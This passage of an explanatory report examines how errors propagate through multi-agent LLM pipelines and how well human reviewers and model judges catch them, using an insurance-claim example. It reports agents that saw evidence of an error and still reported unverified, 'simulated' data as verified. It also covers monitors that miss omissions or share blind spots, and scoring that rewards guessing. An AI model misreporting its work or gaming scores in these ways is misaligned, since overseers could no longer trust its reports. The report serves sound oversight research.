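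In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued unchanged. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools detected a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Often an agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief.

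Wang and colleagues studied only runs that failed, so these proportions don't measure how often agents catch their errors. No person has checked Claude's annotations either, although Claude placed the original error within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the cases where the two could be compared. The records do show that an error can get past a later step even when the evidence needed to catch it is available there.

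Singh and Pawar's exact rates are therefore unlikely to apply to other pipelines, especially those with stronger models. Smaller errors than the ones they planted would probably be harder to catch. Two findings seem more likely to hold elsewhere. A false figure is harder to detect without the source once other agents have built on it, and checks that have the right information and can change the text remove many errors that would otherwise get through.

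### When more agents reduce hallucination

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that passing an answer through more agents can improve it. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all previous answers, then wrote a new version.

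The team split every answer into separate claims, compared the claims with reference facts, and had a language model judge them. This produced a hallucination score between 0 and 1. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

Factual accuracy, a separate measure of how well the claims agreed with the reference facts, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 in the longer chains and from 0.795 to 0.790 in the shorter ones. When the team followed individual claims between agents, they classified 35.2% as corrected and 19.4% as weakened, meaning less risky but not fully corrected. Only 7.3% got worse. But agents deleted 11.4% of the claims, and in another 3.8% they damaged or removed something true.

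A less specific answer can therefore get a better hallucination score without being more useful. If a draft says the damage came from an earlier leak, an agent could lower the score by writing that the cause is uncertain, but the insurer would still not know whether to pay. Retrieving outside documents gave a hallucination score of 0.352, worse than the chain's, but its factual accuracy of 0.815 was the best of the methods the team compared.

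Part of the improvement comes from using different models. In the main runs, each model's average score matches the average for one position, so GPT-5.3 appears always to have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Llama may write answers that score better in any position. When the team tried other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.418 it averaged when it went first. A little over half of the improvement therefore remains when GPT-5.3 is compared in both positions.

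The two propagation studies are less contradictory than they look. In both, later agents removed some errors. Even without checks, Singh and Pawar's pipeline kept only 60.7% of the planted figures and dropped or replaced the rest. Singh and Pawar also found that an error became harder for a detector to find after other agents had built on it.

The agents' tasks also differed. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent answered the same question and could compare the earlier answers with what it had learned about DNA or Rome in training. Singh and Pawar's agents produced new material from one company's figures, and the later agents never saw the filing. An insurer's pipeline is closer to the second case, because a model can't use general knowledge to check whether a particular kitchen had an earlier leak. *Hallucination Cascade* lists chains with planted errors in its setup, which would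 have allowed a closer comparison, but reports no results from them.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that access to clean information matters. The researchers gave teams of agents questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. When they put a factual error into the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. It fell by only about 2 to 4 points when they put the error into one agent's input. The other agents still had the correct text, which probably helped them resist the false information. Most of the agents in Rodrigues's trip-planning runs likewise had the correct destination in their own instructions, and they usually reported the wrong one as somebody else's claim.

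### What the last reviewer can see

A human or model reviewer who sees only the finished text will have trouble catching an early error. In the burst-pipe claim, the reviewer would need to see the invoice to find the mistake.

Singh and Pawar's detection rates give a rough idea of what matters most. The same model judge's detection rate was 21 percentage points lower at the end than at the beginning. At the beginning, the program with the correct figures had a rate about 20 points higher than the judge did without them. Replacing the judge with the strongest model they tested raised the rate by 15 points. The gap between the weakest and strongest models was 36 points, so the reviewer's ability matters too. The study included no human reviewers, whose detection rates might fall by more or less when they work from finished text.

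*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gives a more extreme example of the value of the record. Models with access to a registry had to identify documents that were no longer in force. They did no better than a simple lookup in the same registry, even after the researchers removed some of its links.

Whether the reviewer can see the file can also reverse the order that Zhong's rule recommends. In the first version of the earlier insurance example, it was best for the person to go last, which cut the error rate from 7.2% to 5.5%. Suppose the person sees only the finished letter and so corrects 20% of the errors instead of half, while still introducing errors into 2% of correct claims. The final error rate would be 7.6%, slightly higher than the 7.2% without a reviewer.

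The same problem arises when a model reviews last. After the person's work, a model that reads the file lowers the error rate from 11.6% to 5.9%. If it reads only the draft and corrects 30% of the errors, the rate stays at about 11.7%. An insurer that compares a person with a model when only one of them has the invoice is therefore measuring the effect of having the invoice as much as the reviewers' ability.

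An early check is easier because few later steps have used the error yet. A reviewer comparing the extracted cause with the invoice needs to read only one line, while a reviewer at the end may have to redo the analysis and rewrite the letter. But an early check can't protect the homeowner if a later step misreads the policy, so the last reviewer still needs the invoice, the policy and the authority to stop the letter.

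Pipelines can also avoid rewriting important facts. Lin and Yeh's system copies results directly from the statistical software's output files into the manuscript, so no language model has to restate them. An insurer could keep the plumber's exact words at every step, alongside any summary. Singh and Pawar suggest that such structured records might prevent errors from becoming hidden, but they did not test them. Copying also preserves extraction errors, so the insurer would need to keep a link to the original invoice with the plumber's words.

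## Whether human reviewers improve the result

A reviewer who has the invoice, the policy and the authority to stop the letter can still increase the number of wrong decisions the insurer makes. Review helps only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, and we can only learn how often people do each by measuring it. In most of the well over a hundred experiments on people working with AI, people made a decision themselves with a model's advice, a slightly different task from checking a decision the model has already made.

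### Deciding with a model's advice

The JAMA essay on autonomous medical AI relies on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools 370 results from 106 earlier experiments. Those experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

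People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

| Results included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involve creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
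| AI alone better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People alone better than AI alone | +0.46 |

The relative skill of people and the AI made the largest difference. In one experiment, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People alone judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly, and people with the AI judged 69% correctly, so they must have replaced at least 5% of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. People alone identified 81% of the birds, and people with the AI identified 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, so the difference in results came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

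This is discouraging for human review, because organisations most want to automate tasks that a model does better than their staff. But in more than 95% of the set-ups, people made the final decision, usually by working through the whole case with the AI's suggestion beside them. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a cautious reviewer who changes only clear mistakes. The studies date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few involved generative models, and their results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

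Most participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only 10 included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it came from only 24 results and could be due to chance. No experiment compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

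An insurer's reviewers often get no feedback on wrongful refusals, because a homeowner who accepts one never tells them about it. Insurers could try sending the results of appeals and audits back to whoever signed off the case, which would cost little.

Average accuracy can also understate a reviewer's value. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when AI alone is more accurate. A reviewer who causes ten extra overpayments of $40 but stops one wrongful refusal of a $20,000 claim adds nine errors overall but prevents far more harm than they cause.

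People have done somewhat better in trials of generative models in medicine, especially when researchers planned how the doctor and the model would work together. In the GPT-4 diagnosis trial that the JAMA essay cites, doctors using the model scored far below the model alone. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, doctors without GPT-4 scored 74%, only two percentage points below those who had it. The trial didn't measure why, but the doctors may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions.

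*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on 70 doctors who worked through the same cases with a customised GPT-4. The model compared its analysis with the doctor's, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% with conventional resources, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section.

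The gap between the AI alone and the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, but the team graded only 30 of the AI's own answers, too few to rule out a real gap. Since GPT-4 did about equally well on its own in both trials, the doctors' improvement probably came from the design. The doctors in the later trial were also more used to such tools.

Doctors using a model have also scored about as well as the model alone on treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led trial, 92 doctors worked through cases with no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. However, graders gave credit for good points and deducted nothing for wrong ones, so a doctor who deleted a hallucinated drug interaction from the model's answer would have gained nothing. The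 trial therefore can't show whether doctors correct a model's errors.

Reviews of the wider medical literature have found similar results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI improves clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely achieve full complementarity. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they judged the case first, and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for teams, usually on short-term task measures rather than patient outcomes.

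A well-designed process can therefore bring doctors close to a good model's accuracy. There is much less evidence that having a doctor review the model's decisions makes them more accurate. An organisation needs to know whether it does before it pays for a reviewer.

### Checking what the model has written

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) tests review inside a pipeline more directly. The pipeline rewrites a résumé to suit a job advertisement, uses the rewritten résumé to write interview questions, and comments on the candidate's answers. If the first stage invents a certificate, the second may produce a question about it.

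Takano ran the pipeline 180 times on ten synthetic résumés, each paired with two advertisements. In 60 runs, nobody intervened. In another 60, a person checked the rewritten résumé against a list of the candidate's real claims and corrected it before the next stage. In the last 60, nobody reviewed the résumé, but a strict prompt told the model not to add unsupported facts or exaggerate existing ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the résumés, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for claims that the original didn't support.

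| Version | Résumés with an unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no reviewer | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Ordinary prompt, human reviewer | 75.0% | 2.82 |
| Strict prompt, no reviewer | 50.0% | 0.92 |

The reviewer removed 59% of the unsupported claims, but only 14 of the 58 résumés that had contained such claims (24%) were free of them after review. If a résumé contains seven unsupported claims and the reviewer has an independent 59% chance of removing each, the chance of removing all seven is about 2.5%. An organisation that needs a document to be entirely true should therefore measure review by how many documents are fully corrected.

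The reviewer caught obvious inventions but missed many plausible ones. The reviewer removed all six invented identities, such as a fictional name on a résumé that had none, along with 70% of the claims to qualifications on a prepared list of things the candidate lacked and 64% of the altered versions of real claims. The figure was only 55% for other new claims and for missing qualifiers, as when the model drops "basic" from the description of a skill. The extraction step made a similar error in the burst-pipe claim when it dropped "no sign of".

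The strict prompt did at least as well as the reviewer on these measures and cost almost nothing. But the difference in the share of flawed résumés was not statistically significant, and the reviewer did better on one type of error. Nearly every advertisement asked for something that was listed as missing from the candidate's background. Before review, 47% of the rewritten résumés implied that the candidate had it, compared with 2% after review and 5% with the strict prompt. Takano attributes the reviewer's success to the last item on the checklist, which was to compare the résumé with each job requirement.

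Takano didn't test the strict prompt and the reviewer together. If the reviewer had removed 59% of the claims that still appeared under the strict prompt, about 0.4 claims per résumé would have remained. The actual number might be higher, because reviewers who find fewer errors may look less carefully.

The only reviewer, Takano, had also designed the experiment. Takano had a list of every true claim and limited sessions to about two and a half hours, which are better conditions than most reviewers get. Even so, Takano approved one résumé without edits, contrary to the protocol, and left it in the results. Takano also checked 20 of Gemini's verdicts by hand, and 18 were right. The résumés were synthetic, and real ones may be messier.

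The measured review also came after the first stage, when errors are easiest to find. A reviewer at the end of the pipeline might have removed fewer. Because almost every résumé contained errors, nearly any reviewer who corrected some of them would have helped. Only two résumés were free of unsupported claims before review, and one of them had an unsupported claim afterwards. Two résumés are far too few to estimate how often review introduces new errors. The newer Claude Fable 5 produced unsupported claims in 18 of 20 résumés with the ordinary prompt, so the problem is not limited to older models.

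Doctors did worse when most of the drafts were correct. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to check 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained planted errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. One draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors flagged it. 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

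A doctor who reads only the draft could overlook something it leaves out, such as an instruction to go to hospital. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors in this study caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

These doctors corrected about a third of the wrong drafts. If a model gets 2% of drafts wrong, a reviewer like that improves the output only if they spoil fewer than about 7 in every 1,000 correct drafts. The study is small. It shows that review is a weak safeguard against a model's errors, but it doesn't show that the drafts made care worse, because it had no comparison group of doctors writing replies without AI, who would also have made some mistakes.

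### Software that points to the evidence

People can check much more accurately when software takes them to the relevant page. The best evidence comes from a study of default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, and the court's research attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each.

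Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In another 10%, the court should have awarded less. Six of 92 randomly sampled requests for judgment had a major defect, but the court rejected none of the 92. The court staff did not have the AI assistant, so people can approve bad cases even when they have no machine to defer to.

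The researchers then recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave them up to ten minutes per case. Some students also had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted supporting passages from the court filings. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the filings before the assistant used it.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than students alone. They relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. Averaged across the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. In the meta-analysis, people usually made the results worse when the AI was better than they were, but the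 students did not lower the assistant's accuracy.

The gains were largest on requirements where students had to search many pages for a date, an amount or an address. The files averaged about 55 pages, and checking a quotation is much quicker than finding it.

The assistant also reduced false alarms. In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews involved a major defect that should have prevented judgment. Students with the assistant caught nine of these and students without it caught eight, but students with it rejected 9% of the sound cases, compared with 18% for those without it. When students checked whether the plaintiff had asked for too much money, the assistant instead helped them detect errors. They caught 17 of 18 with it and 11 without it.

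These figures also show that overall accuracy can be misleading when errors are rare. A reviewer who approved every case would have missed all 11 major defects, but would still have been right about whether a case had one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the assisted students.

The students were beginners, whereas court staff have often handled hundreds of cases. The students also had an explicit checklist and more than twice as much time as the court's attorneys take. The assistant might help more under real time pressure, because unaided staff can't read 55 pages in four minutes. But hurried staff might also accept its recommendations without opening the quotations.

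### Accepting too much and overruling too much

Reviewers can fail by accepting a model's errors (automation bias), which lowers c, or by replacing its correct answers (unwarranted override), which raises n. Early research focused on automation bias. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions in simulators and caused radiologists to miss cancers.

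According to the In-Mind article, people overriding AI is now the more pressing problem because AI is often more accurate than the person checking it. The article links overrides to algorithm aversion, which the JAMA essay also describes, and to a wish among people responsible for a decision to contribute something to it.

A model's advice can also make a good answer worse. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's opinion after forming their own improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but made them worse in 12 (about 8%).

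Reviewers differ widely in how often they reject an AI's findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used hospital records to study radiologists who looked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, with the help of AI. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The radiologists may have learned to recognise when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. Their monthly workload nearly doubled, which would encourage less careful checking, but patients' death rate didn't change.

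In the same study, when radiologists overrode the AI and diagnosed a clot it had not found, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Many of the overrides may therefore have been mistakes. But treatment can also clear a clot, and patients who have another scan may differ from those who don't.

Rare errors encourage both automation bias and unwarranted override. Suppose a reviewer has a doubt about a draft refusal, and the only alternative is to pay. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the reviewer should overrule the model only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is wrong are

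[e/(1 − e)] × L,

where e is the model's error rate on these drafts and L is how many times more often such a doubt arises over a wrong draft than over a correct one. If the model gets 20% of refusals wrong, the doubt justifies overruling it when L is above 4. If the model improves until it gets only 2% wrong, L must be above 49.

As a model improves, a reviewer who keeps acting on the same doubts will eventually spoil more drafts than they correct. If they notice that their doubts are nearly always unfounded, they may stop looking for errors. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors in their study similarly became less vigilant because most of the drafts were correct. In that study, 22% of the drafts contained errors. With a model that gets 2% wrong, reviewers might catch an even smaller share of the errors.

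The required L also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a wrongful refusal is five times as harmful as a wrongful payment, an L of about 10 is enough at the 2% error rate. An insurer should therefore want its reviewers to overrule refusals more readily than payments.

Good sources help reviewers avoid both failures. A contradiction between the letter and the invoice may well be 49 times more common with wrong drafts than with correct ones, but a vague feeling that a refusal looks harsh rarely will be. Checking the invoice also reveals errors in drafts that read smoothly. Sources don't prevent every unwarranted override, though. Fact-checkers who could search the web still overruled GPT-4o too often.

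Reviewers need sources even when the model explains its decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations. For example, a fluent explanation of why an earlier leak voids an insurance policy doesn't help a reviewer discover that the leak never happened.

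Time pressure and high volume mainly encourage reviewers to accept drafts, because overruling a draft takes more work than the few seconds needed to approve it. Cigna's doctors worked so fast that they could hardly have done anything but accept. Automation can also add to the volume. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system, where software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, so the unwanted ones added to their reading.

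An insurer could reduce unwarranted overrides by asking reviewers to cite the passage in the file that contradicts the model before they overrule it. This would also stop them from acting on knowledge from outside the file, so they would need to be able to pause a case and make enquiries. Telling reviewers to trust the model more would be easier, but it would probably make them accept more of its errors.

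A model's answers can also shift toward a person's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, some doctors gave the AI their own answers before it produced its supposedly independent analysis. The AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers, but in a sample of 29 such cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, the figure was 3%.

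When a person works before the model in a pipeline, the model may repeat that person's opinion instead of checking it. If a loss adjuster writes "looks like an old leak to me" and is wrong, the model may make the same error. The insurer could give the model the adjuster's photographs and measurements first, and add the adjuster's conclusion only after the model has produced its own.

### Measuring an organisation's own reviewers

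Results vary so much by task and person that an organisation needs to test its own reviewers. Michelle Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that many organisations overestimate the systems they already have, and recommends randomised comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Averages from such a comparison would still not show whether people and the model make mistakes on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on clinical AI, proposes that hospitals count four kinds of case: those where the clinician and the model are both right, only the clinician is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are wrong. The researchers knew of no published count of this kind for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

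The overlap between a model's errors and a reviewer's gives a rough idea of how many errors the reviewer could correct. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a claims handler working alone gets 12 of those 20 wrong. The handler would probably correct at most about eight of the model's errors, unless the draft or its sources revealed something the handler would otherwise have missed. If the handler instead got 10% of all claims wrong, independently of the model, they would get only about two of the 20 wrong and might correct the other 18.

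To measure c and n directly, the insurer has to save each decision before and after review and have an independent assessor judge both versions. At a 2% error rate, 1,200 decisions would contain about 24 errors, enough to estimate c to within roughly 20 percentage points. The estimate of n would be much more precise because it would rest on the almost 1,200 correct decisions.

Planting errors would reduce the number of decisions the insurer needs, but reviewers who often see planted errors will be more alert than in ordinary work. The insurer could instead spread a few over several months of real cases and remove any that the reviewer misses before the letters go out. Telling reviewers afterwards which they missed would also give them the feedback that most of the experiments lacked.

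## Whether software can do the checking instead

Human reviewers take minutes over each case, while a second model can read a file for a few cents. If software could find the deciding model's errors, an organisation would no longer have to choose between human review and no review. Simple programs can already check figures as they pass from one step to the next, but only if somebody has supplied the correct figures. To catch errors that this comparison would miss, an insurer could have another model check each decision against the file. It could also have the deciding model rate its confidence in each decision, and send the doubtful claims to a person.

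### A hundred planted errors

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI set-ups, including two commercial review tools. Litvak made some errors by altering statements and others by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. Litvak had to replace an early set of errors because the models found them too easily.

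The best set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors at a cost of about 30 cents per paper. The worst, one of the commercial tools, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged it. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the gain from combining results came from using different systems.

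Catching 71% of errors is better than the human reviewers did in the résumé and patient-message studies, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the test can't show how often these systems would spoil correct work. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 440 more than it needed to identify the planted errors it caught. Some of those extra comments probably pointed out real flaws in the original papers. The 11 set-ups made 3,641 comments in total, so finding the 93 catches means sorting through about 364 comments per paper, many of them presumably repeats. In a pipeline without human review, another program would have to do the sorting, with its own correction rate and new-error rate.

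A language model also decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only a few of its decisions. The overall result is plausible, though. In a University of Chicago study that Litvak cites, the best set-up found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields.

### Facts that are missing

If the record of a burst-pipe claim leaves out the plumber's note, it may contain no false sentences for a checker to find. Fox and colleagues studied this problem in AI-drafted notes of medical consultations. Earlier audits had found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

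The team checked notes against transcripts of the consultations, then removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. A model judge read the transcript and scored the note. Eight versions of the judge scored notes with an added or altered fact below the correct originals 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For notes with an omission, the figure was 50% to 63%, where chance would give 50%.

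In a working pipeline, the judge has no correct copy of the note for comparison, so it has to detect omissions from the note alone. The two versions of the judge that caught the most omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes that had one, but also 32% of the complete notes.

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy. They told the judge to check for completeness, asked for a score instead of a yes or no, asked eight times and combined the answers, reworded the instructions, and had a program search for better ones. These changes mostly made the judge more or less likely to call any note incomplete, but not much better at telling which ones were. The team's explanation is that an omission, unlike a false statement, gives the judge nothing to compare with the transcript.

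The researchers had more success when they had the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. Doing this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Doing it all in a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If one note in ten lacked an important fact, the single prompt would flag 37 of the 100 flawed notes in a batch of 1,000, along with 56 of the 900 complete ones. Most of its flags would be false, and it would miss the other 63 flawed notes.

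Some of the original failure may come from how the team ran the judges. To keep costs realistic, they switched reasoning off in the eight versions and in the tests of the five remedies. Under those conditions, the single prompt that worked scored 55% in the twin comparison, little better than chance. With reasoning on, it scored 67%. The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs model judges, so the recommended fix calls for some caution, although the company's own judge did almost no better than chance on omissions.

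An insurer may find it easier to list the facts a model should check for. A consultation can cover anything, and the team's step-by-step version extracted about 39 facts from each one. A burst-pipe claim, by contrast, always needs a date, a cause, a cost and any evidence of earlier damage. A fixed list would let a model check for those four items every time, but it would not help the model catch a fact that nobody had thought to include.

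### A longer record and a stricter judge

A checking model can also reject too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models oversee an AI assistant that recommended restaurants. Each of the 19 tasks set several requirements, such as low prices and good service, and supplied excerpts from customer reviews. The assistant recommended either a restaurant that met every requirement or one that failed exactly one, in which case an excerpt always revealed the failure. For the same recommendation and reviews, the team varied only the record of the assistant's work, from no record to a step-by-step account stating that the assistant had verified each requirement.

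The overseers caught more than 99% of the bad recommendations, whatever the record contained. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurants they described, the overseers rejected 39% of the good recommendations with no record and 60% with a detailed one. The rejection rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for two of Anthropic's Claude models rose less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

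Half of the recommendations in the experiment were bad. Wrongful rejections would be a bigger problem in an ordinary pipeline, where fewer outputs are bad. If an insurer's model gets 2% of its drafts wrong, 980 of every 1,000 are correct. At the pooled rates, adding a detailed record would raise the number of correct drafts rejected from about 382 to 588 and catch less than one additional error. If people had to check every rejected draft, they would then read more than half of the insurer's claims.

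The missing names explain much of this. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the models cited difficulty telling which restaurant a review described, and none did once the team labelled the reviews. With the most detailed record, labelling reduced Qwen3-Next's wrongful rejections from 96% to 65%. In three of the five models, however, wrongful rejections still rose as the record became more detailed. Some of these models treated a requirement as unmet when no review confirmed it.

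An insurer should therefore label every excerpt with its source document, and give the checking model the invoice itself instead of a long account of how carefully the first model read it. The experiment is less reassuring about errors that are hard to see, because the evidence against each bad recommendation was always visible. Chen and colleagues accept that a persuasive record might still hide a mistake deeper in a file.

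### When two checkers miss the same errors

Since model checks are cheap, an insurer could run several. How much each one adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the others. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both miss 10% and the second checker adds nothing. More generally, the share that both miss is

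m² + r × m(1 − m),

where m is the share that each misses alone and r is the correlation between their misses. Correlation is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, measured such correlations on a task that matters to insurers, telling real photographs of damage from AI-generated ones. They collected 200 real images, such as dented cars, broken appliances and receipts, and used six image generators to produce 1,200 imitations. Four models judged every image, and 136 members of the public judged 20 each. The correlation in which images were judged correctly was 0.66 to 0.84 between two models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. The table applies the formula to these figures.

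| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Errors both miss if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checkers | 0 | 1% |
| A person and a model | 0.26 to 0.34 | 3.3% to 4.1% |
| Two models | 0.66 to 0.84 | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| Checkers with identical misses | 1 | 10% |

The four models caught an average of 44% of the fake images. If their errors had been independent, about 10% of the fakes would have got past all four, but 38.8% did. An insurer that had a person review images only when the models disagreed would have let all of those fakes through.

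Pooling Litvak's 11 reviewing systems helped, but they tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, about one planted error in 6,500 would have escaped all of them, but seven in 100 did. The systems overlapped partly because some used the same model with different settings.

The low correlation between people's errors and the models' makes people useful as checkers only if they don't also reject many correct cases. The members of the public wrongly called 36% of the real photographs fake, while the models never did. If 2% of the photographs an insurer receives are fake, a reviewer like these would catch about 13 of the 20 fakes in every 1,000 claims and wrongly suspect about 350 honest claimants. The participants had no training and no claim file, so a claims handler who can compare the photograph with an invoice should do better.

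Shared failures are older than language models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee had proposed a reason the year before, that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. The paper also cites a comparison of doctors and language models on 2,133 written medical cases, which agrees with the photograph study. The doctors' errors differed from the models' more than the models' errors differed from each other.

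*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (October 2026) recommends that hospitals do its four-way count of errors before they adopt a model. In its hypothetical example, clinicians working alone get 9.5% of 1,000 cases wrong, the model gets 7.5% wrong, and both are wrong on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71% of cases, so they fail together 2.1 times as often as they would by chance. The paper suggests that a hospital might refuse a model if this ratio is above 1.2.

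That limit seems too strict. In the example, the clinicians are right on 80% of the cases that the model gets wrong, so a clinician who caught even half of those errors would be a valuable reviewer. The correlation is only about 0.1. With the same error rates and the correlations from the photograph study, the ratio would be about four or five. A hospital would also need a very large audit to pass. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and a model whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

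The number of cases in which only the model is wrong is a better guide to whether review is worthwhile. However, when the clinician and the model disagree, the paper sensibly recommends sending the case to a second clinician who works independently, instead of automatically deferring to either.

### What a model's confidence is worth

The deciding model could also help identify its own doubtful decisions by reporting its confidence in each one. That confidence should be calibrated, and it should also be higher for correct decisions than for wrong ones. A model that reports 80% confidence in its decision on every insurance claim and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the insurer can't use its confidence to choose which claims to send to a person.

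A model abstains when it declines to answer, which in a pipeline means passing the case to someone else. Many tests discourage this. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that rewarding right answers without penalising wrong ones gives models, and the laboratories that train them, an incentive to attempt every question.

The incentive is easy to see in the arithmetic. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs w points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − w(1 − p) on average. Guessing then pays only if

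p > w/(1 + w).

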